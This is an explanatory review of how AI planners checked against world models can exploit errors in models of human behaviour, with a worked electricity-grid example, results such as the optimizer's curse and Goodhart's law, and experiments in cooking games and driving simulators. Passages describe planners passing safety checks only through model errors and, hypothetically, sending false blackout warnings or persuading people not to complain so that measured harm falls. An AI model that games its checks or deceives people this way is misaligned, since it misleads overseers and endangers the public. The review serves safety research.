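# Planners that exploit errors in models of human behaviour, and sets of models as a defence

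## Plans, world models and models of people

An AI planner is a program that searches for a plan that scores well by some measure, such as low cost. A plan, or policy, is a rule for what an AI system does in each situation it may meet. One line of work in AI safety aims to let very capable planners act in the world without anyone having to trust them. The planner may propose any plan, but it takes effect only if a separate program can show that the plan is safe in a mathematical model of the world.

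A world model often has to predict what people will do. If the prediction is wrong, a plan checked against the model can pass and still cause harm. A stronger planner may make this worse, because it compares more plans and so has more chances to find one that passes only because of the mistake. The main proposed defence is to check each plan against a set of models of people (called a credal set) instead of a single best guess.

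### The three-part design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the effects of the AI system's actions. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of some harm. The verifier is a program that checks whether a plan meets the specification in the world model, and must produce a certificate that other people can audit. ARIA, a British research funding agency, follows the same design in its Safeguarded AI programme.

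The components depend on one another. Developers can write "at most a 1% chance of a blackout" as a formal specification only if the world model has some state that counts as a blackout, and the verifier needs both the specification and the world model before it can compute anything. But Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the planner. Much of the design's appeal is that the planner can be a neural network whose workings nobody understands, because the guarantee applies to what the network proposes.

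The guarantee may be a proof that the plan never breaks the specification, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does. If neither is feasible, the verifier may produce an estimate of such a bound that converges on the correct value as the computation runs longer. All these results are about the world model, so they hold in the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate.

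Engineers routinely do this kind of checking on a small scale. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews twenty-five years of one method. An engineer writes a model of a system that behaves partly by chance, states a property in a formal logic, and runs an algorithm that works out whether the property holds. A typical property is that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02. Engineers have checked airbags and satellites this way. For pacemakers they had to add a probabilistic model of the heart, because whether the device works depends on what the heart does.

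Where the system has choices to make, the usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the situations that may follow each action. The same mathematics can check whether a given plan meets the specification or search for one that does. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) introduces new users to Storm, a verification program that can extract plans from such models. Storm also accepts models that give a range for a probability instead of an exact value.

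### Why the model has to include people

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from specifications about outcomes in the world. If an AI system translates computer code from one language to another, for example, a specification of the first kind could require the old and new programs to do the same thing. Checking that takes no theory of human behaviour. Harm is an outcome, however, and people's decisions usually come between an AI system's output and an injury or a blackout. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch for a self-driving car therefore includes models of humans and what they want.

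People also change their behaviour in response to the system, which makes them harder to model than most machinery. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This record is evidence of a low failure rate, but the rate may not stay low if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

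Some planners make direct use of these reactions. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) observes that a robot cannot treat people as mere moving obstacles, because people respond to what it does. For example, you brake if a car begins to merge in front of you. In Dragan's driving work, the planner computes the human driver's best response to each candidate plan for the car, which is the set of actions that would maximise the human's own reward if the car carried out that plan. It then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward, taking the human's response into account. That is, it maximises R(plan, response(plan)), where R is the car's reward and the function "response" is the human model.

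A car that treats other drivers as obstacles tends to be overcautious and may never manage to join a highway. In a driving simulator, Dragan's car earned significantly more reward than the obstacle-avoiding version. It sometimes merged in front of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would slow down, which is a good plan only if the driver does.

Frequent replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction. Dragan describes a study in which 234 people solved route puzzles with a simulated robot. The team finished faster when the robot recomputed its plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to its original plan for both of them, because people tended to depart from that plan immediately. Replanning helps only when there is still time to act differently.

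### Kinds of human model

A human model is the part of the world model that predicts how people behave, including how they respond to the AI system. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, judge such models by their accuracy and by how well they generalise to new situations, and find that theories of human decision-making have tended to improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. They also report that engineers ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a control system, and they have to reply that none exists. There are instead a handful of approaches with different weaknesses.

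The standard one in AI research is noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out, "value" stands for the expected value of an action to the person:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

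To get actual probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity they always choose the best. With only two options the formula becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this two-option form to people comparing two answers from a language model. It points out that a single fixed β treats every departure from the better option as uniform random noise. Many human errors are systematic, such as misjudging high and low probabilities or weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. If most people choose the worse of two options, no β from zero upwards will fit their choices, because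 the formula always gives the better option at least an even chance. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no parameter values can make it match the real behaviour. The paper therefore lets β vary from one judgement to the next, with a lower value where a language model detects signs of a known bias.

Imitation fits a model directly to records of what people did, without most of this theory. How well it works depends heavily on the amount of data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between pairs of gambles. With 90 pairs to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. On a later dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network outperformed every existing psychological theory.

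Given plenty of data, imitation can come close to reproducing human behaviour. Dizdarević and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used a large collection of human games to build stand-ins for human players of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The summary statistics of 50,000 simulated games were nearly identical to those of the human games.

Summary statistics are weak evidence about rare situations, though. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied the unwritten meanings that Hanabi players attach to hints. Experienced players sometimes read a hint about one card as a message about another. Such plays made up only about 4% of the total in one set of human games, but people differed most from the study's artificial agents in these plays. The agents had learned by reinforcement, not imitation. A model of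 human behaviour could miss a habit like that and still get nearly all the averages right.

Researchers now also use language models to simulate people. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations*, Chen, Karaduman and Kuang (2025) had language models act as households with a home battery. Each day for twenty days, they decided whether to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it alone as electricity prices changed. Each household had a persona, from a profit-minded "Thinker" to an intuitive "Feeler". When the simulation included blackouts, the households put a secure supply ahead of profit. The study compared their behaviour with mathematical benchmarks, such as the best possible battery schedule. The response to blackouts sounds plausible, but nobody knows how closely it matches that of real households, because data on them in blackouts are scarce and costly to collect.

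Simulated people have turned out too agreeable when researchers compared them with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks with 451 people and with 31 language-model simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, because simulated customers volunteered information early and pushed back less when things went wrong. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies a cruder fault in simulators of this type, which is that the simulated user cannot decline the goal at all. The simulation therefore cannot reveal willingness, because the designer has built it in.

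The simplest models of human behaviour are handwritten rules, such as "households move their flexible electricity use to the cheap hours". Rules are easy to inspect, which matters a lot when a safety guarantee depends on the world model, but they are also easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that electricity customers often keep to their habits or put convenience ahead of savings.

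### An electricity grid on a winter evening

In an invented example, an AI system controls an electricity grid, and its safety specification requires the probability of a blackout on a winter evening to be at most 1%. The planner has found two plans. Plan A runs a reserve power plant, and the risk of a blackout is then 0.5% whatever people do. Under Plan B, which is cheaper, the system asks households to cut their demand. The risk is then 0.2% if they respond and 10% if they don't. For simplicity, either all the households respond or none do.

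The human model puts the probability of a response at 0.95. The verifier therefore computes the risk of plan B as

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.19% + 0.50% = 0.69%

This is below the limit, so plan B passes. Plan A also passes and is the safer of the two, even according to the model. But the specification only sets a limit, and the planner chooses the lowest-cost plan that passes, which is B.

Now suppose that the true probability of a response is 0.80. The real risk is

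0.80 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 10% = 0.16% + 2.00% = 2.16%

| | Plan A: reserve plant | Plan B: ask households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk if households respond | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Risk if they do not | 0.5% | 10% |
| Risk in the world model (response probability 0.95) | 0.5% | 0.69% |
| Real risk (response probability 0.80) | 0.5% | 2.16% |

The verifier's arithmetic is correct and the specification is sensible, yet the grid runs at more than twice the permitted risk. A smaller error in the model of household behaviour could also break the limit, because plan B meets the specification only if households respond with a probability of at least about 0.918.

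Any of the usual kinds of human model could produce the response probability of 0.95. In a noisily rational model where responding is worth one unit more to households than ignoring the request, β = 2.94 gives 0.95 and β = 1.39 gives 0.80. A modeller who estimated β on mild evenings, when turning down the heating costs little comfort, could easily arrive at the higher value. An imitation model would have the same problem if its records included few very cold evenings. Simulated households that cannot refuse would push the probability towards 1, as would a hand-written rule that customers do what the grid operator pays them to do.

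This case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the human model is wrong, which evidence about how households behave on cold evenings can settle. The second is whether the planner's search finds the error, which depends on the planner and the plans available to it. If plan A had been the only option, the same wrong number would have done no harm, but a planner with thousands of options has many more ways to end up relying on it. Choosing a plan that does well in the model because of an error in the model is usually called model exploitation, a term that does not imply intent to deceive. The third question is whether checking many human models would prevent this. In the grid's case, that depends on whether the set includes a response probability low enough to make plan B fail.

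## Why search finds plans that pass only because the human model is wrong

Ordinary search can lead a planner to rely on flaws in the human model, even if the planner has no insight into people or those flaws. The planner generates candidate plans, and the verifier uses the world model to compute a risk for each one. Because the human model is imperfect, some of the computed risks are too high and others too low. The planner discards the plans that fail and picks the cheapest of the rest. When that plan is carried out, its actual risk depends on how real people behave.

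When the human model makes a safe plan seem dangerous, the check rejects the plan and the only loss is a missed saving, but a dangerous plan that seems safe passes and remains a candidate. Errors that make plans seem safer than they are therefore accumulate among the plans that pass, even if the model errs equally often in both directions.

### What selection does to a small error rate

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are safe and 9,000 are unsafe. The verifier passes every safe plan, but errors in the human model make it also pass 1 in every 1,000 unsafe plans. So 1,009 plans pass, 9 of them unsafe. A plan picked at random from these would be unsafe about 0.9% of the time (9/1,009), which makes the check look fairly good.

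Now suppose that unsafe plans are cheaper than safe ones, which is plausible because precautions cost money. The cheapest plan that passes is then unsafe whenever at least one unsafe plan passes. If each of the 9,000 unsafe plans passes independently with probability 0.001, the chance of this is

1 − 0.999^9,000 ≈ 0.9999

The verifier is no worse than before. The risk went from 0.9% to almost 100% because the planner chooses by cost and not at random. It also depends on how many plans the planner looks at:

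| Candidate plans | Unsafe plans among them | Chance that the cheapest passing plan is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 99.99% |

A random choice among the passing plans would stay below 1% in every row. 10,000 candidates is not many for a current system. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested a standard planner for simulated robots that tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates per plan.

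The argument doesn't need to assume that the planner ranks every unsafe plan above every safe one. Even if only one unsafe plan in ten ranks above all the safe ones, the chance that at least one of the nine passing plans does so is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%.

### The optimizer's curse

In that example the verifier's answer was simply right or wrong. Usually a model gives each plan a number, and the number is off by some amount. One might hope that errors which average out to zero do no harm. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved that they do. Let each option i have a true value μ_i and an estimate V_i that is correct on average, and let i* be the option with the highest estimate. Then

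E[V_i* − μ_i*] ≥ 0

On average, the chosen option is no better than its estimate, and it is worse whenever errors sometimes lead to the wrong choice. Let j be the option that is truly best. The winning estimate is at least as high as j's estimate, so E[V_i*] ≥ E[V_j] = μ_j, and μ_j is at least as high as the true value of whichever option wins. For costs and risks, where lower is better, the inequalities reverse, and the lowest estimate is on average too low.

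How large is the effect? If N options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the winning estimate is too high by s times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This is 0.85 s for 3 options, 2.04 s for 30, 3.24 s for 1,000 and 3.85 s for 10,000. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit that does not require the options to be equally good:

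expected overstatement ≤ s × √(2 ln N)

For 10,000 candidates the limit is 4.29 s, provided extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The curse then grows slowly, and going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds only about 0.6 s. With a strict safety limit, though, even a small error can be enough to let a plan pass when it should fail.

In the electricity grid example, plan B asked households to cut their demand, and it met the 1% limit on blackout risk only if they responded with a probability of at least 0.918. Suppose the operator could run plan B in any one of 200 districts and estimates each district's response probability from records of 50 past requests. The true probability is 0.80 everywhere, so plan B is unsafe in all of them. The records are unbiased, and their average across the districts will be very close to 0.80. But the best record will on average show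 a response to about 47 of the 50 requests, or 94%, and a planner that is free to choose the district has a 98% chance of finding at least one with a record good enough for plan B to pass.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options, and a correction they issued in 2007 gives the right figures. The expected disappointment falls from 0.85 s when the options are equally good to 0.54 s when each is better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, and to 0.07 s when the steps are three standard deviations. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for the general case, which in its simplest form is

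overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score is too high by 1.9 σ if half of the variation is real, but by only 0.04 σ if 99% of it is.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior judgement of how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. An operator who knew that the 200 districts were similar would discount a record of 94%. This works if the operator knows roughly how large the errors are and how they are distributed, but it offers little protection if the human model is wrong in a systematic way that nobody has thought of.

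### Goodhart's law applied to human models

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this as a problem for safety specifications, which may have to be very accurate if the planner is strong. It is also a problem for the human model, because the verifier computes a measure of risk and the planner searches for plans that bring that measure below a limit. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

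Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal, as with the district that has the luckiest record. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless says it seems the easiest of the four types of Goodhart to beat, because a Bayesian correction can account for it.

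Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the grid operator asks households to turn down their heating by x degrees, and the share that refuse is really 2x + x² percent. The records contain only requests of up to one degree. Over that range, a simpler rule of 3x percent fits almost as well, and both give 3% at exactly one degree. A five-degree request saves far more electricity, so the planner will tend to choose it. The simple rule predicts that 15% of households will refuse, but 35% do. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case where the rule is correct for the observed range but something different happens beyond it. For example, households might comply with every request until their pipes are at risk of freezing, and then refuse them all.

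Causal Goodhart arises because acting on a variable is different from observing it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills slow the wind. The same problem could arise with a model of people. In past records, households that opened the grid operator's app usually responded to requests, because people who were willing to help tended to open it. A planner that relies on this pattern could send alerts until nearly everybody has the app open. This would raise the predicted response without making people more willing to help.

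Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with their own goals, in this case the people being modelled. If the operator pays households for using less electricity than in the previous hour, some will switch everything on beforehand to collect a larger payment for switching it off. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started to breed them. A human model fitted before the payments began doesn't include this behaviour.

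More data of the same kind would help with the district records, because noise shrinks as samples grow. It would do little for the other examples. For example, more records of one-degree requests wouldn't directly show how people react to a five-degree request.

### How a plan changes the people it depends on

Some of these failures can happen with any complicated system, but people are harder to model because they also notice plans, form opinions about them and adjust. Researchers call one version of this performative prediction, in which making a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, an app predicts the fastest route, many drivers take it, and the route becomes congested. The usual notation is D(θ), the distribution of outcomes after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. For a planner,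 the equivalent is D(plan), the distribution of people's behaviour once the plan is in operation.

A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) seems to go too far in claiming that such effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. But a planner uses its predictions to choose what to do, and people experience the result. Economists have known this problem since the 1970s as the Lucas critique. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) summarises it, policy rules derived from an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

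Suppose the grid's human model puts the response probability at 0.95, which is correct for the first request of the winter. Each request, however, multiplies the probability of a response to the next one by 0.98. The probability is 0.93 for the second request and 0.912 for the third, already below the 0.918 that plan B needs, and by the tenth it is 0.79. If the operator used to send one request a winter, the records don't show this decline, and the model passes every test against them. The planner then sends many requests because they look cheap and reliable under the model, and sending them lowers the response probability below what the model assumes.

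Search also tends to find plans unlike those in the data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model", which will systematically find predictions that are too optimistic, including where no data support them. "Adversarial" describes the effect of the search, and the planner need not be hostile. Records of human behaviour mostly cover what organisations have already tried. A new plan that is much cheaper than any of these probably depends on people doing something they have seldom done.

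Plans can also work by changing what people believe. If a human model predicts that households respond more readily when they hear that a blackout is imminent, a planner that writes the messages will favour that warning, whether or not it is true, unless the specification forbids it. The prediction may be accurate for the first warning but badly wrong by the fifth, once people have noticed that the blackouts never come. The problem is worse if the world model infers harm from what people report, because a plan that persuades people not to complain would then reduce the measured harm without reducing the real harm.

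### Error on past data and error under the chosen plan

How wrong can a model be before a check against it loses its value? The standard result is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a plan's value in a model can differ from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version and then improve it. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full amount, where γ is a number below 1. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event at the next step. If the model has the rewards right, the lemma is

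|value in the model − real value| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The planning horizon, or the number of steps that matter, is roughly 1/(1 − γ), so the limit grows with the square of the horizon. One factor of the horizon comes from adding up rewards over many steps. The other arises because a wrong prediction at one step puts the model in the wrong situation at the next.

With γ = 0.99, the total value can be at most 100. If ε is 0.01, the lemma allows an error of up to 99, which makes it almost useless. Lobel and Parr noticed that the usual proof counts the same lost probability more than once. Their version allows an error of about 50 in this case, and they construct an example with exactly that error, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

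In the central step of their proof, they show that after t steps the distributions of situations in the model and in reality still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^t. This is useful for safety specifications because, if the description of a situation records whether harm has occurred, the real probability of harm within n steps can exceed the computed one by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same expression in a footnote, as a simple example of how to allow for an unreliable world model. They suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and that a plan provably meets the specification in the model. They conclude that the plan will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is about 0.905 for ε = 0.001 and n = 100. The formula holds if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has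 been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, adding up the chances still guarantees a probability of at least 1 − nε = 0.900, which is almost the same.

In practice, 0.905 is also a weak guarantee compared with the specifications people want. Suppose a 100-step plan has a computed risk of 0.69%, like plan B, and the limit is 1%. With ε = 0.001, the real risk could be as high as 0.69% + 9.5%, about ten times the limit. To guarantee 1%, ε would have to be at most about 0.00003, or one error in 32,000 steps. It is hard to imagine a general model of human behaviour that accurate. However, the bound assumes that every wrong prediction leads to harm, and many wrong predictions about people are harmless.

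The greater difficulty is obtaining ε. The simulation lemma requires it to hold in every situation and for every plan, while the footnote requires it to hold only at the steps the chosen plan goes through. But a developer can readily measure only the average error over past data, which is the error under the plans that were running at the time.

Suppose a human model is always right, except about households that have already received two requests in the same week, where it is always wrong. Such cases make up 0.1% of the records, so a test on the records gives an error rate of 0.001. The planner can change how often they come up:

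| Share of steps in the badly modelled situation | Chance that the model is right for all 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1%, as in the records | 0.905 |
| 1% | 0.366 |
| 5% | 0.006 |

The human model is the same in every row, and so is its score on the test data. A plan that never sends a third request would have no error. But if the model overestimates how well people respond to third requests, plans that use them will seem efficient and safe, and the search will favour them.

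One can try to repair the bound by adding a penalty for departing from past practice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives such a result. With rewards of at most 1, the error in a plan's value is at most

(√2 γ / (1 − γ)²) × √(average error on the data) + (2√2 / (1 − γ)²) × √d

where d measures how much the new plan's choices differ from those of the plan that produced the data. (Both the average error and d are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.) More data can shrink the first term, but it has no effect on the second. At γ = 0.9 no plan can be worth more than 10, and the second term alone reaches 10 when d is 0.00125. That is about the difference between choosing an action 50% of the time and 52.5% of the time. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound, but a good score on past data guarantees very little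 about a plan that does anything new.

An alternative is to collect data under the new plan. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) did this with simulated robots. Its world model sometimes predicted that a cube would attach to the robot's arm when the grasp had missed, and better search could not correct that error. The researchers ran the planner, recorded the results, including failures, and retrained on the recordings. Success on the harder tasks rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. They do not establish when exploitation will recur. A failed grasp in a simulator also does no harm, but collecting failures from a model of household behaviour means having some blackouts.

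### When search does not find the error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks one plan above another when the second is actually better. It proves that, outside trivial cases, such a pair exists whenever the model's ranking of plans differs at all from the true ranking and the planner can vary its action probabilities continuously. This holds even among near-optimal plans. But the result does not show that the planner will pick either plan in the pair, or that either is unsafe.

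The same work also proves that small errors permit only small reversals. If no next-step probability is off by more than δ, and the effective horizon is H steps, the model and reality cannot rank two plans in opposite orders with both gaps in value larger than about δH². For δ = 0.001 and H = 10, that is 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 10. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for choosing the option with the highest estimated score. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the chosen option's true score is at most 2e below the best, and the choice is optimal if the best option leads the next by more than 2e. Again, the error limit must hold for every candidate.

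The outcome of pushing up a measure also depends on how common extreme errors are, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, pushing the measure up keeps improving the goal. For example, if the error is uncorrelated with the goal and has a quarter of its variance, each extra unit of the measure improves the goal by about 0.8 units. But they also construct a case with frequent extreme errors in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

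The reassuring half of this applies to a planner that minimises predicted risk. The planner in the grid example instead minimises cost while keeping predicted risk within the limit. It therefore tends to choose plans that pass narrowly, and a modest error is enough to make such a plan unsafe.

Results from robot experiments, where the model's errors concern physics rather than people, are also mixed. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners, which use the slope of the predicted score to improve a plan, with planners that sample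 at random. All the planners overestimated their reward by nearly the same amount. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated slightly more than the others over longer horizons, but combining gradients with sampling did not seem to exploit the model more than sampling alone.

Under some conditions, the planner in the example of the 10,000 plans would probably still choose a safe plan. If errors are unrelated to cost, the lowest-cost passing plan is unsafe only about 0.9% of the time, however many plans the planner examines. If only 90 of the 9,000 unsafe plans depend on human behaviour and the verifier catches all the others, the chance of choosing an unsafe plan is 8.6%, even when unsafe plans always cost less. The chance is the same for a planner that examines only 100 candidates, although a weaker search has other drawbacks.

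The assumption that errors in a human model are independent is also questionable, because one wrong idea about how people respond affects every plan that relies on their response. Suppose 99 human models in 100 pass no unsafe plans, and the remaining one passes a tenth of them. The average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the planner now ends up with an unsafe plan only 1% of the time, when the developers happened to build the bad model. More search makes little difference, and the developers should worry mainly about whether they have the right model.

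The least likely of these conditions to hold for human models is that errors are unrelated to cost. Public cooperation is cheap. In the grid example, households provide for almost nothing what the reserve plant has to burn fuel to provide. If the human model overstates people's cooperation, the plans that pass because of the error are the ones that leave out the expensive precaution. If it understates their cooperation, those plans fail the check. So wherever cooperation can replace something that costs money, the dangerous errors will tend to occur in the low-cost plans.

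## Experiments in which planners relied on wrong models of people

According to the selection argument, a planner will come to rely on the mistakes in its human model that make plans that take little effort look good. An experiment can show up to three things: that the human model was wrong, that the planner did worse than the model predicted, and that the search steered towards the error. The third is the hardest to show, because researchers have to hold the human model fixed, make the planner search or train harder, and see whether the gap between predicted and actual results grows. Otherwise, a bad result may only mean that the human model was poor and that any plan based on it would have suffered.

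The early experiments, from 2019 to 2021, used small models of people in games and driving simulators. Much of the recent work is about AI agents that train with language models that simulate users.

### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points, which go to the team. Of the five kitchens, Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Coordination Ring requires the cooks to circulate without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for different jobs, in Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit it is quicker to pass onions over a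 counter than to carry them around it.

Carroll and colleagues chose a cooperative game because a wrong prediction about a partner does more harm than one about an opponent. In their example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. An agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake.

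The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half and fitted an imitation model to each half. They used one model as a training partner for some agents and the other as a stand-in for a human at test time. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents, which amounts to assuming that a partner will play as they do. These agents scored very well together, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-trained agent used only the top pot, and waited for its partner to deliver a soup from there while the partner was filling the bottom one. Agents that trained with the imitation model did much better, though not as well as agents that trained with the stand-in itself.

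The study also tested a planner in the strict sense, a search algorithm that computed near-optimal moves given a human model. This was feasible in only two kitchens. The planner did well when it had the exact model of the stand-in. With the imitation model from the other half of the recordings, it did far worse, often getting stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scoring little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues attribute the loops to a shortcut that kept the search manageable. The planner and the human models always took the single most likely action, so no random move could break a deadlock. The result therefore exaggerates the harm the wrong model would do in a less rigid setting. But the planner with the exact model used the same shortcut and still did well, so the shortcut was harmful only in combination with the wrong model. Both models described the same population of players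 in the same kitchens, and each came from about eight games.

With real people the differences were smaller. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had trained with the imitation model scored higher than the self-trained and population-trained agents in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). Carroll and colleagues think the gap shrank because people worked out the self-trained agents' habits and adapted to them, which the stand-in could not do.

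These figures exclude 41 games. Some had broken recordings, but in many the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-trained agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding those games is reasonable when comparing cooking skill, but a safety check would have to cover people who behave like that.

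The Overcooked experiments show that the models of people were wrong and that performance suffered, but not that search exploited the models' errors. Carroll and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to exploit the imitation model's mistakes in situations outside the recordings, but they did not measure whether it did. The agent optimised against this imperfect model was also the best of the three with real people, which counts against any simple claim that optimising against a flawed human model does more harm than good.

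The researchers did notice a related problem in most kitchens. Agents that trained with a competent human model from the start let the model earn the points and never learned to play well, because leaving the cooking to a partner was easier than learning to cook. To prevent this, the researchers had to train each agent with copies of itself first.

### Drivers who may not give way

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, studied three manoeuvres in which another driver may or may not yield: a left turn across oncoming traffic, overtaking, and a right turn into an occupied lane. They trained a model to predict how two cars respond to each other and compared several planners in a driving simulator. Each planner made 90 attempts at locations not in the training data.

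One planner looked for the most likely pair of trajectories, one for each car, that would take its own car to the goal, so it planned the other driver's behaviour as well as its own. If the model gives the driver a fair chance of either yielding or not yielding, this planner can pick the future in which the driver yields and then drive as if that were certain. Rhinehart and colleagues call this planner overconfident. Their own contingent planner chose a rule for reacting, such as edging into the intersection and then turning or waiting depending on what the oncoming car did. A cautious planner ignored its own influence on the other driver and committed to a single path, which in practice meant waiting.

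| Planner | Reached the goal | Reached it as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | 82 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Cautious | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Contingent | 83 of 90 | 82 of 90 |

The cautious planner missed the stricter standard because it was slow. The overconfident planner had a near-collision every time the other driver did not yield, but it would score the same as the contingent planner if only arrivals counted. The table has no figures for collisions, and the other drivers followed scripts written for the experiment.

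The overconfident and contingent planners used the same learned model, whose training data included drivers who refused to yield. The false assumption that the other driver would cooperate came from the planning objective, and the search settled on this favourable error because the objective rewarded it. The experiment did not vary how hard the planner searched. A verifier that used the same model to compute the probability of a near-collision would probably have rejected the overconfident plans, since the model was good enough for the contingent planner to avoid the danger. This failure is therefore easier to prevent than one in which the human model is wrong.

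In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) tested what happens when a planner's model of other drivers is wrong, with partly reassuring results. In their simulation, a car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The other drivers differed in eight hidden traits, such as desired speed, following distance and politeness. The better planners used each car's movements to update their estimates of its driver's traits but, unlike some robots' planners, did not estimate how far to trust the human model as a whole.

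A planner that treated every driver as average often reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations, defined as hard braking or very slow driving by any car. The most sophisticated planner, which also considered what it might learn later in the drive, typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the simple planners.

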